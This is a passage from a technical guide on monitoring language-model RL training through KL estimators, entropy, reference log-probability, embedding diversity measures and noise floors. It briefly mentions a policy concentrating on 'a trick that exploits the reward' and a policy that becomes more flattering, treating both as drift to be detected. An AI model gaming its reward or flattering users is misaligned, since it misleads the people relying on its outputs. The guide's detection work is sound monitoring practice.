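Setting α = β gives the ordinary penalty. If rewards are equal and α is twice β, the best policy is proportional to the square root of the reference's probabilities, so example A's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Slocum and colleagues tested the idea in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. When α was twice β, short stories about a doctor varied more than under ordinary DPO, and the text was less garbled than when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.4.

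### The parts move before the KL does

KL has its minimum where the policy equals the reference, so a small policy change of size ε increases it in proportion to ε². Entropy and reference log-probability usually have no minimum or maximum there, so they change in proportion to ε.

Suppose training sharpens example A's reference slightly by raising every probability to the power 1.1 and rescaling. The first token goes from 0.50 to 0.52. Entropy falls by 0.036 nats and reference log-probability rises by 0.034, but the KL is only 0.0017, about a twentieth of either change. Entropy and reference log-probability can therefore reveal early narrowing while the KL still looks like zero. Both also depend on the prompts, because some questions allow more varied answers than others. Measuring them on a fixed set of prompts keeps a change in prompts from looking like a trend.

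The direction of each change, relative to the reference's own values, narrows down the explanation:

| Reference log-probability | Entropy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The policy is narrowing onto text that the reference already favoured |
| Lower | Higher | The policy is spreading out, either by exploring or by becoming incoherent |
| Lower | Lower | The policy is concentrating on text that the reference finds unlikely, such as a rare correct method or a trick that exploits the reward |
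| Higher | Higher | Sampling noise or a bug, because the KL would have to be negative |

In Example B, where the policy explored and adopted a new token, entropy rises from 0.008 to 0.500 and reference log-probability falls from −0.008 to −1.382. When entropy and reference log-probability both fall, their effects on the KL add up instead of cancelling, so the KL rises quickly and the rise is visible on an ordinary plot. The KL is least informative when the policy narrows onto text the reference model favours.

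### Scoring the responses

A reference log-probability of −150 nats for a response means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is the log-probability the reference model assigns to its own responses to the same prompts.

1. Fix a set of prompts. Sample several responses to each from the policy, at temperature 1 and without top-p. The stored responses used to measure the forward KL can serve as the reference's set.
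2. Have both models score both sets. For each response, record its total log-probability under each model and its length.
3. Compare the policy's responses with the reference's on each prompt, then average the differences over prompts.
4. Report the result per response and per token, with the average length beside it.
5. Plot the individual scores too. A simple summary of the lower tail is the share of the policy's responses that score below the reference's own tenth percentile for that prompt.

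If nothing has changed, that share is about 10 per cent. Narrowing onto typical text pushes it towards zero, and unusual text raises it.

For the narrowed policy in example A, the scoring gives these four averages:

| Responses written by | Scored by the reference | Scored by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | −0.759 | −0.379 |
| Reference | −1.142 | −1.750 |

The policy's own responses have an average log-probability of −0.379 under the policy and −0.759 under the reference, so KL(π‖π_ref) is −0.379 + 0.759 = 0.380. The reference's responses average −1.142 under the reference and −1.750 under the policy, so KL(π_ref‖π) is −1.142 + 1.750 = 0.608. A model's entropy is minus the average log-probability it gives its own responses, which is 0.379 for the policy and 1.142 for the reference.

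Training code already has the log-probabilities of the policy's responses under the policy and the reference model, because k1 is their difference. Lambert's example code adds up the token log-probabilities under each model and subtracts one total from the other. Logging the two totals before the subtraction adds almost no overhead. If the code also has the full next-token distributions, it can calculate the entropy at each position exactly, which is less noisy than averaging −log π over sampled tokens.

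### How trained models score under their starting point

Researchers usually publish these scores as perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A response's k1 per token is the log of its perplexity under the reference minus the log of its perplexity under the policy.

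In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems from Qwen2.5-7B and from a version trained with SimpleRL. They then computed the perplexity of both sets under the original model. The perplexities of the trained model's responses matched the lower part of the original's distribution, the pattern that narrowing produces. The researchers conclude that the original model was already likely to write such responses.

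The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the earlier 500-token response, five shifted tokens made the text about three million times less probable under the reference than under the policy, but raised its perplexity by only 3 per cent. Low perplexity shows that the text is mostly predictable, but a few decisive tokens barely change the score. Also, with 16 responses per problem, the lowest-scoring tenth contains only one or two.

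*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a broader version of the same pattern. It scores 16 responses to each problem in several test sets at different points in training. As training went on, the policy's responses became more probable under the base model, while the base model's responses, both correct and incorrect, became less probable under the policy. The second trend is better evidence of lost coverage because it comes from text that the policy no longer writes.

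A model's outputs can score well under the reference model even when the model has collapsed to a single answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check step by step. For one test problem, they sampled 16 proofs from each of several trained models and scored each proof under the model that wrote it and under the base model. All the models' proofs were highly probable under the base model, with very similar perplexities, but the model trained by GRPO with no KL penalty had written the same proof 16 times. The reference score didn't distinguish this model from the others, but counting the different proofs did. This was a single problem, perhaps one with an obvious proof, so the result shows that the reference score can miss a collapse but not how often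 it does.

Other work uses the spread of the scores to look for variety in the responses. *SAGE* (2026) sampled 64 responses per model to two geometry problems and found more responses with high perplexity under the base model when training included its exploration methods. The paper interprets this as a sign that rare lines of reasoning survived. Garbled or mistaken text would also increase the number of high-perplexity responses, so an engineer would need to read them or check their answers. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) instead scores each response under the model that wrote it. On one competition question, its method gave a lower median perplexity than GRPO but a wider spread, a combination that an average alone would not show.

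### Entropy during a collapse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that the average entropy of an agent that answers questions by searching fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats per token over 250 steps. The run didn't crash, but learning stalled because the responses in each group became more alike and earned similar rewards, which left GRPO with little to compare.

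The KL could have stayed low throughout. If the policy began as a copy of the reference and its reference log-probability rose by 0.10 nats per token, the fall of 0.118 in entropy would have produced a KL of only 0.018 nats per token. (This is an illustration, not a figure from the run.)

A coding agent in the same book collapsed much faster. Its entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. That run had a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. When Verma gave the search agent a bonus for entropy, its entropy rose out of control, and a smaller bonus only slowed the rise. These are individual runs from one practitioner's logs, so they show what can happen but don't give a threshold that would apply elsewhere.

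A universal entropy threshold is unlikely to exist, because entropy's usual trend depends on the algorithm. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why entropy collapses under GRPO while DAPO and GSPO (a variant that clips the probability ratio of whole responses) partly preserve it, and recommends monitoring entropy throughout training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) associates entropy near zero with a policy that hardly responds to new training data. But low entropy can also be the right result on a task with one good answer, and Verma advises reading it alongside validation scores and reward variance.

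Yue and colleagues tested how much of the lost coverage was due to low entropy. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explained only part of the loss.

One likely reason is that a higher temperature spreads probability at every token without restoring methods the policy has nearly stopped using. If a response has two possible openings and the policy starts one method once in 1,000 responses, a temperature of 1.2 raises that only to about once in 300. Much of the added entropy can come from other tokens, such as harmless changes of wording. Two models can have equal entropy and differ greatly in which problems they can solve.

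### Where these readings go wrong

Repetitive text can have a high reference log-probability, because once a phrase has repeated several times, a language model often gives a very high probability to another repetition. Suppose a 500-token response starts with 20 tokens that each have a reference log-probability of −1 nat, then loops through 480 tokens that each have a reference probability of 0.99. The total is about −25 nats, or −0.05 per token. If the reference's ordinary text averages −0.5 per token, the looping response scores much higher than normal writing. A policy that wrote only this response would have zero entropy, so the problem would be visible in the entropy log. If the policy alternated between many loops, counting repeated phrases would be a more direct check. Korbak and colleagues list the frequency of repetitions, along with perplexity and entropy, as measures of distribution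 collapse.

Comparing log-probabilities per token can give the opposite result from comparing them per response when lengths differ. If the reference writes 300 tokens at −0.5 nats each and the policy writes 600 at −0.3, the policy's text is more probable per token but less probable per response, at −180 nats against −150. Length also affects entropy comparisons. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that the entropy of whole responses is the expected sum of the token entropies, which differs from the average that most code logs. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), for example, divides by response length when it defines policy entropy. If the search agent's responses stayed at 300 tokens, the fall in its average token entropy from 0.188 to 0.070 would lower the response entropy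 from 56 to 21 nats. If they grew from 300 to 1,000 tokens, the response entropy would rise to 70 nats.

Neither reference log-probability nor entropy measures correctness. Mao and colleagues note that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable under its own distribution, not that they are correct. In the earlier problem with two correct methods, the policy that always gives the common wrong answer and the policy that always uses method A both have zero entropy, and the wrong one has the higher reference log-probability.

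As with the exact sum, a bug in the scoring makes both k1 and this check wrong. If a wrong prompt format lowers the reference log-probability by 0.2 nats per token, k1 rises by the same amount and the two parts still add up to k1. Rescoring a few responses with a separate program is therefore still necessary.

Entropy offers one partly independent test. On samples from the policy, the average of −log π over the sampled tokens should match the exact entropy calculated from the full distributions, apart from noise. In the two-token example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the exact entropy is 0.50 nats. If the sampler runs at a temperature of 0.5 while the code scores at 1, the sampled average is 0.30, and the gap reveals the mismatch without using the reference. The test misses the error if the code also scores at 0.5, because both values are then 0.22.

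## Checking with embedding similarity

The logged KL, the exact sum, the reference log-probability and the entropy all depend on the two models' token probabilities, so one fault in the scoring code can distort all of them. Embedding similarity uses only the text of the responses. A separate model, the encoder, turns each response into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the check compares these lists.

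A fault in generation, such as a wrong prompt format, still affects this check because it changes the text itself.

### From a response to a vector

An encoder is usually a language model trained to represent text rather than generate it. It computes a vector for each token and combines them, often by averaging, into one vector for the whole text. Training moves the vectors of texts with similar meanings closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. A popular small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, represents each text as a vector of 384 numbers.

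Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Many papers report the cosine distance, 1 − cos, so that a higher value means more variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) labels this distance "Sent BERT", after a family of encoders. But *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a column with nearly the same name in which lower is better.

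### Drift in meaning and lost variety

Embedding similarity between the policy's and the reference model's responses to the same prompt shows drift in meaning. Comparing the policy's responses with each other also shows whether they have become more alike.

Suppose the reference solves a problem by method A 60 per cent of the time and by method B 40 per cent of the time. Two responses that use the same method have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and two that use different methods have one of 0.5. Methods C and D are new, and the same two values apply to them. The mean similarities are then:

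| Policy | Policy to reference | Among the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Always uses A | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Always uses B | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Uses C 60% of the time and D 40% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Always uses C | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When the policy narrows to method A, the similarity among its own responses rises from 0.71 to 0.90. Its similarity to the reference also rises, but only slightly, because a response that uses A is closer to the average reference response than a second reference response would be. To an engineer who tracked only policy-to-reference similarity, the policy would appear to have moved closer to the reference.

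The policy that uses C and D shows the opposite pattern. It has kept its variety but no longer says what the reference says.

### Taking the measurement

1. Choose a few hundred prompts and keep them fixed. Before training, draw two independent batches of responses from the reference, with the same number per prompt in each.
2. At each checkpoint, draw the same number of responses from the policy, with the same temperature, top-p, length limit and prompt format.
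3. Embed everything with one encoder and don't change its version during the run.
4. For each prompt, compute the mean similarity among the policy's responses, among the reference's responses, and between the two sets. Leave out comparisons of a response with itself.
5. Compare the two reference batches in the same way. Their differences are the noise floor, the amount by which the values vary when nothing has changed.
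6. Average over prompts, and look at the prompts with the largest changes.

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, which gives 120 pairs per prompt. In the example above, the mean similarity among 16 reference responses to a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.026 from the choice between A and B alone. Averaging over 100 such prompts reduces this to about 0.003, so a rise of 0.02 would be clear. Mistakenly including each response's comparison with itself would raise the mean similarity from 0.71 to 0.73 without any change in the model.

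Both models need the same sampling settings, because a lower temperature makes any model's responses more alike. Unlike the KL formulas, this check doesn't require temperature 1, so an engineer who wants to know what users will see can use the settings users will have.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the Vendi score

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines the three similarities into one measure of how far apart the two sets of responses are:

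MMD² = E[ k(p, p′) ] + E[ k(q, q′) ] − 2 · E[ k(p, q) ].

Here p and p′ are the vectors of two independent policy responses, q and q′ those of two reference responses, and k is a similarity function. With cosine similarity as k, MMD² is zero for the unchanged policy, 0.13 for the one that always uses A, 0.29 for the one that always uses B, and 0.61 for the one that always uses C. The narrowing to A, which barely showed in policy-to-reference similarity, shows clearly in MMD².

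If a shared topic adds the same amount to every similarity, that amount cancels out of the formula. But MMD with cosine similarity compares only the average directions of the two sets, so it misses a change in spread that leaves the average unchanged. The alternative k = exp( −(1 − cos)/σ² ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, also responds to changes in spread. On a small batch, the MMD estimate can be slightly negative, as k1 can. *MAUVE* (2021) introduces another measure of the gap between two bodies of text, designed for comparing machine-written text with human writing.

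*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure of variety within a single set. The code puts the similarities of n responses into an n × n table, divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ),

the exponential of an entropy. It is 1 if all the responses are identical and n if all their vectors are perpendicular, so people read it as an effective number of different responses.

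The Vendi score can be higher than the number of methods, because responses that share a method still differ a little. For example, 16 responses that all use method A, with pairwise similarities of 0.9, have a score of 1.76. The score also depends on the number of responses. With eight responses and the same similarity, it is 1.60, so only scores from sets of equal size are comparable.

The Vendi score can distinguish sets of responses that have the same mean similarity. Ten responses that use A and six that use B have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a Vendi score of 2.7. If every pair of the 16 responses had a similarity of 0.70, the score would be 3.9.

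The choice between such measures affects the result. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of datasets with 10,000 items each. Within each series, only one property changed: the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the groups were. They checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but its average rank correlation with the true order fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences. On the same sentences, the Vendi score reached 0.77, and a measure called Graph Entropy did best with 0.88.

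Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance, but they tested it on thousands of sentences about many topics. Their advice may not carry over to a training run, which has perhaps 16 long responses to one prompt. The mean is also easy to interpret and supplies the terms of MMD, so it makes sense to keep it and log the Vendi score beside it.

### What reinforcement learning did to variety

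In their early study, Kirk and colleagues used PPO and a learned reward model to train the policy, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The reference was the supervised fine-tuned model that the policy started from. At β = 0.05, the policy's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the reference's, but there was no meaningful difference when measured with a classifier that judges whether statements contradict or imply each other.

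They also compared one summary for each of 500 posts, and the policy's summaries were only slightly less varied than the reference's. This comparison can reveal a model that gives similar responses whatever the prompt. It would detect the collapse to a single answer in Ye and colleagues' majority-vote runs, as long as the encoder received only the final answers.

Kirk and colleagues then trained models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting that a stronger penalty might preserve variety. Higher values reduced the variety of responses to a given post and generally made the summaries worse, so raising β to restore variety in these runs would have reduced it further. According to the formula for the best policy, a larger β should increase variety by moving that policy towards the more varied reference, so the cause was probably the training process rather than the objective. One possibility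 is that their code rescaled the learning signal to a standard size, which would magnify noise in the KL term once the penalty outweighed the reward, but they didn't test this.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined reinforcement learning separately from the earlier training stages. They compared 13 published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from each checkpoint at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The "Think" models reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The "RL-Zero" models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

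The mean cosine distance between responses fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
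| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning caused little of the average loss of variety, but on the school maths problems of GSM8K it cut the Instruct model's distance from 0.141 to 0.078. RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety but was much less accurate than Think, scoring 50 to 61 per cent on GSM8K against Think's 93 per cent.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can partly reverse the narrowing caused by DPO. The Think models' small recovery fits this, but the Instruct models went through the same kind of training and narrowed further. The study also had no matching run with a penalty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of omitting it. The comparison also doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who used a learned reward, a different task and a higher sampling temperature.

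On creative writing prompts, the Think model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in content. An index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Word counts alone would have suggested that the stories had become more diverse. Word-based and embedding measures don't always disagree. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), both fell during the training of OLMo-2-7B with human feedback, as did a measure of how improbable each response is under a language model given the other responses as context.

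Part of the loss of variety is desirable, because it comes from the model concentrating on correct answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 57 to 64 per cent of the drop in distance remained on maths, but less than 10 per cent remained on the HumanEval programming tasks. Variety among correct responses is useful in practice. Two of their models each solved about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct responses. Taking the majority answer of 16 samples raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15 per cent and the other's by 7 per cent.

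*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found a similar loss without using distances between vectors. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers had each model write stories that began with "Once upon a time", labeled the stories by content, and computed the entropy of the labels. The tuned versions had much lower entropy than the base versions, and in most settings it fell further as the models grew. The tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

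### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant published human diversity ratings in 2021 that later papers have used to test such measures. Kirk and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the Sentence-BERT measure agrees well with human ratings, while Karouzos and colleagues cite it as evidence that automatic measures lag behind people. Both claims can be true if the measure agrees with human ratings, but less closely than people agree with each other.

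*PLDiv* (2026) used the same ratings to compare four diversity measures with five encoders on story completions, dialogue replies and three-word completions. Its own measure, based on the shape formed by the vectors, hardly responds to repetition, so it correlated better with the human scores once the researchers had removed exact duplicates. This insensitivity to repetition makes it a poor choice for detecting collapse. A policy that gives one answer 15 times and another once has lost most of its variety, but with duplicates removed it looks the same as a policy that gives both equally often.

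Using a language model to judge variety has a different weakness: its rating can drop because the writing is worse, even if the variety is the same. Slocum and colleagues used such a judge alongside cosine distances from two encoders, and found that the judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse.

Embedding distance can err in the other direction. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to reward diversity in groups of conversing models. The distance between separate runs increased, but only because each run had started repeating its own nonsense words. High entropy is ambiguous in the same way, and reading a few responses resolves the ambiguity.

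### What the encoder overlooks

Responses to the same prompt share a topic, and the topic accounts for much of each response's embedding vector. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises the usual definition of textual similarity for relying mainly on topic and ignoring negation. Under that definition, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar because both are about the colour of a horse, even though they contradict each other.

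*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which the encoder rates a negation as more similar than a harmless edit. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the sentences instead gave 0.98, so no threshold could accept the harmless edit and reject the negation.

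A wrong step in a long solution is just as easy to miss, since a changed sign or digit may alter one token in hundreds. In experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, the Think model's answers on GSM8K had a mean distance of 0.051. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, accuracy fell by 18 per cent, but the distance was still 0.052. The contradiction classifier's score did rise, from 0.70 to 0.87, where 0 means that the answers imply each other and 1 means that they are unrelated. The researchers attributed this rise to more varied wrong answers.

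Some encoders may handle negation better. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains an encoder on sets of three sentences, such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school". The training moves the second sentence closer to the first and the third further from it. Before relying on an encoder, an engineer can write a few dozen such sets in the style of the task and test whether it ranks them correctly. If a program can check the answers, it should judge correctness instead of the encoder.

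Changing the encoder can also change the results. In tests by Su and colleagues, mean pairwise distance computed with one encoder was poor at detecting how evenly the sentences were spread over topics, but with another encoder it was good. As they expected, an encoder trained on writing style didn't detect semantic diversity at all. A style encoder might be the better choice for detecting a change of tone, such as that of the earlier policy that gradually became more flattering.

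Long reasoning creates a more basic problem, because many encoders ignore everything beyond a fixed length. all-mpnet-base-v2, which Karouzos and colleagues used, processes only the first 384 tokens by default, less than a tenth of a 4,000-token response. Two responses with the same first 384 tokens would get identical vectors even if they reached different conclusions. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between instruction-following models, and suspected that their measures didn't suit the longer outputs.

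Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became more uniform. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) instead embeds whole reasoning paths, using an encoder from the Qwen3 family that accepts much longer texts. A single vector for thousands of tokens can still obscure a decisive step, so the reasoning and the final answer are worth embedding separately. Comparing the reasoning section by section would show where two responses begin to differ.

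Encoders also respond little to paraphrase, which is useful when the KL is high. Suppose the policy writes "thus" at 20 places where the reference gives that word a probability of 5 per cent. The KL is about 60 nats. A check of token distribution shift would flag all 20 places, but the meaning is the same, so the vectors should hardly move. A high KL with embedding similarities at the noise floor therefore often means harmless rewording. But a policy that has started to reverse its conclusions can produce the same readings, so the engineer still has to check the answers.

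## A checking procedure for a training run

Running several of these checks together resolves much of the ambiguity each has on its own. However, no published study appears to have tested all these measures together against a known KL. Amini and colleagues compared KL estimators only with each other, and other researchers studied entropy, token shift or embeddings separately. This is one reason to try the combined procedure on deliberately altered models before trusting it.

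### Record what the code computes

Before training, an engineer should write down:

- the estimator, including any cap;
- the direction, as a formula;
- the averaging: per token, per response, or pooled over the batch;
- the placement, in the reward or the loss, and β;
- the sampling settings, and which engine computes each log-probability;
- the exact reference checkpoint, tokenizer and prompt template.

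Verma keeps a similar file with every checkpoint, and identifies the tokenizer and template by hashes, short codes that change if the file does.

The direction of the KL divergence needs to be written as a formula because papers name the directions differently. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, for example, calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward KL. Even a formula can fail to match the code. Verma tests a faster inference engine using KL(original‖accelerated), but his sample function draws the tokens from the accelerated engine. If the function uses only the log-probabilities of those tokens, without importance weights, it can estimate only KL(accelerated‖original).

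Another useful check is whether the run logs KL at all. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, a guide to monitoring, von Csefalvay (2025) notes that TRL's GRPO trainer logs KL only when β is above zero. A run without a KL penalty (β = 0) therefore needs its own logging code.

The next step is to give the code an input with a known answer. With the probabilities from example A, k1 and k3 should average 0.380 and k2 should average 0.274. If the KL is used in training, the gradient needs a test too. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a TRL bug that affected one GRPO setting. The code weighted each token's KL by the mean importance ratio of the whole response instead of the token's own ratio. If two tokens have ratios of 0.5 and 2, the mean is 1.25, so the first token's KL gets 2.5 times its proper weight and the second's gets 0.625 times.

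According to Bajaj, loss, reward and benchmark scores looked normal, and a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. She concludes that no measurement made during training could have revealed it. Working out the gradient by hand for a small example would have revealed it. The example would need at least two tokens with different ratios, because in a one-token response the mean ratio is the same as the token's own ratio.

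### Test the reference against itself

When the reference model is loaded as the policy, the KL should be zero at every position. The engineer should check the largest absolute log-ratio as well as the mean, because positive and negative errors can cancel when k1 is averaged.

When one program scores the same text twice in the same way, the estimated KL divergence should be exactly zero, but two different programs rarely agree exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* traces part of the difference to splitting a model over different numbers of processors, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Its replacement code keeps the order the same and brings the divergence between a training program and an inference program to zero. According to an analysis quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, varying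 batch size is the main reason the same request to a model can give different results. Scoring the same text again with a different batch size shows how large this effect is.

Numerical precision can also affect whether a small KL passes a check. Verma reports that computing a near-zero KL with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the outcome of one of his tests.

Before adopting a faster inference engine that changes the model's probabilities, Verma requires three things: the engine must shorten the whole training step, held-out scores must hold up after a short training run, and the mean KL from the original engine must be below 0.05 nats per token on 100 to 500 prompts. The KL limit is meant to keep the samples safe to train on, and it is too loose for measuring drift. Over 500 tokens it allows 25 nats, more than the 15 nats from the earlier response with five shifted tokens. For monitoring,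 a more sensible limit on the mismatch is a tenth of the smallest drift worth detecting.

### Compare the estimate with the exact KL

The engineer then compares the logged estimate with the exact next-token KL on a small saved batch, and repeats the comparison once the policy has drifted from the reference model. Passing this test before the first update proves little, because all the estimators are zero when the two models are equal and nearly agree when the models are close.

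*Features as Rewards* (2026) measures KL in a useful way. It computes KL(π‖π_ref) on responses from the trained policy and KL(π_ref‖π) on responses from the base model, both over the full vocabulary. It also averages the KL separately for tokens in factually supported and unsupported statements. For a maths model, separate averages for the reasoning and the final answer would show a change confined to the answer.

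### Noise floors and error bars

An engineer can measure the noise floor for entropy, reference log-probability, embedding similarity and held-out scores by comparing two independent batches sampled from the reference model on the same prompts. Measuring it for the KL takes two batches from a checkpoint that has already drifted, because the KL between the reference and itself is always zero.

Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts. A prompt that invites a new method raises the KL at many positions in all of its responses, so a thousand tokens from one prompt carry much less information than a thousand tokens from different prompts. (The gap between a sampled estimate and the exact KL at the same positions is an exception, since those errors are uncorrelated.)

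Suppose a check uses 200 prompts with eight responses of 500 tokens each, for a total of 800,000 tokens. If the single-token k1 values have a standard deviation of 0.4, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.00045. But if the 200 prompt averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, the correct standard error is 0.0014, about three times as large.

The resampling method is called a cluster bootstrap:

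1. Draw 200 prompts from the original 200 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt together, and recompute the measure.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95 per cent of them give an interval.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) follows this recipe with 100 prompts and 100 responses to each. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the resampling. To compare two checkpoints on the same prompts, the engineer resamples the per-prompt differences, which removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

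The size of the correction depends on the data. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), keeping related items together widened the intervals by 11 to 27 per cent and left the ranking of models unchanged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that the correction could make the standard error up to three times as large.

The bootstrap becomes unreliable with few prompts. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items and had a rare outcome. Some resamples contained hardly any cases of that outcome, and the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) was 0.025 with a standard formula and 0.18 with the bootstrap. A few hundred prompts is a safer minimum.

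Resampling also can't produce a token that the policy never drew. If the fourth token of example A is missing from the batch, it is missing from all 2,000 resamples, and the interval around k3 will be narrow and too low. Variances computed from the full distributions don't have this problem. The interval also doesn't show how much a second training run with the same settings would differ. Verma recommends at least three random seeds before claiming a result.

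### Two models with known faults

A check's noise floor is how much its result varies when nothing has changed. Running the check on two altered copies of the reference model shows whether it detects known changes.

The first copy, the repeater, is briefly fine-tuned on two or three of the reference's responses per prompt. Its entropy should fall, its responses should become more alike, and the forward KL on stored reference responses should rise steeply. Its reverse KL may stay modest, which makes it a good test of whether the other checks reveal changes that reverse KL doesn't show. Another copy that gives the same answer to every prompt tests the comparison between prompts.

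The second, the paraphraser, is trained on reworded versions of the reference model's responses. Another model can write these, and a program or a person should confirm that the answers haven't changed. Token shift and reverse KL should rise well above their noise floors, while embedding similarity and held-out scores should stay close to theirs. If the embeddings move as far for the paraphraser as for the repeater, the encoder is too sensitive to wording and needs replacing.

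A check can detect one kind of change and miss another. *No Model Required* (2026) estimates entropy from text alone. In six rounds of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this estimate revealed the collapse because the text repeated phrases, and the paper recommends it for detecting that kind of collapse. The estimate didn't reveal the change when a model repeatedly rephrased texts.

The repeater can also show how small a problem the checks can detect. In the embedding example, the reference responses had a mean similarity of 0.71. Replacing a quarter of the responses to each prompt with copies of one response that uses the common method raises the mean to 0.74, a clear difference with 100 prompts and 16 responses to each. Replacing a tenth raises it by only 0.008, about twice the standard error of the difference.

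The controls got their faults from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may produce others, such as a collapse confined to the final answer. A check that misses the repeater is unsuitable, but catching the repeater doesn't guarantee that a check will catch other faults.

### How often to run each check

The following schedule is a starting point for a run with 1,024 responses per update.

| When | Checks | Approximate cost |
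|---|---|---|
| Before the run, and after code changes | Known answers, reference against itself, noise floors, the two controls | Two short fine-tuning runs and a few thousand responses |
| Every update | k1, k3, largest per-token value, reference log-probability, entropy, response length, spread of rewards | Almost nothing, since the code has most of the numbers |
| Every 25 updates, or after an alarm | Exact KL and token shift on 64 saved responses | Scoring 6 per cent of one batch with both models |
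| Every 100 updates | Forward KL on stored responses, embedding similarity, held-out pass@1 and pass@16 | Generating 3,200 responses, about three batches |

Entropy needs logging at every update because Verma's coding agent lost nearly all of its entropy in about 30 updates. He writes that warnings typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Response length is also easy to track. Von Csefalvay regards a collapse in its variance as a sign that the policy has settled on one template. He suggests investigating when the mean length moves by more than 30 per cent, or the variance by more than 50 per cent, from a baseline taken before training.

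Fixed thresholds for the KL are less useful. Von Csefalvay's example code warns when any of several logged quantities exceeds 0.5, although one of them, `policy/approxkl_avg`, measures the change between successive policies rather than drift from the reference. A threshold must also be defined as either per token or per response. Verma suggests starting with a ceiling of about 0.5 but recommends calibrating it on stable runs of the same kind.

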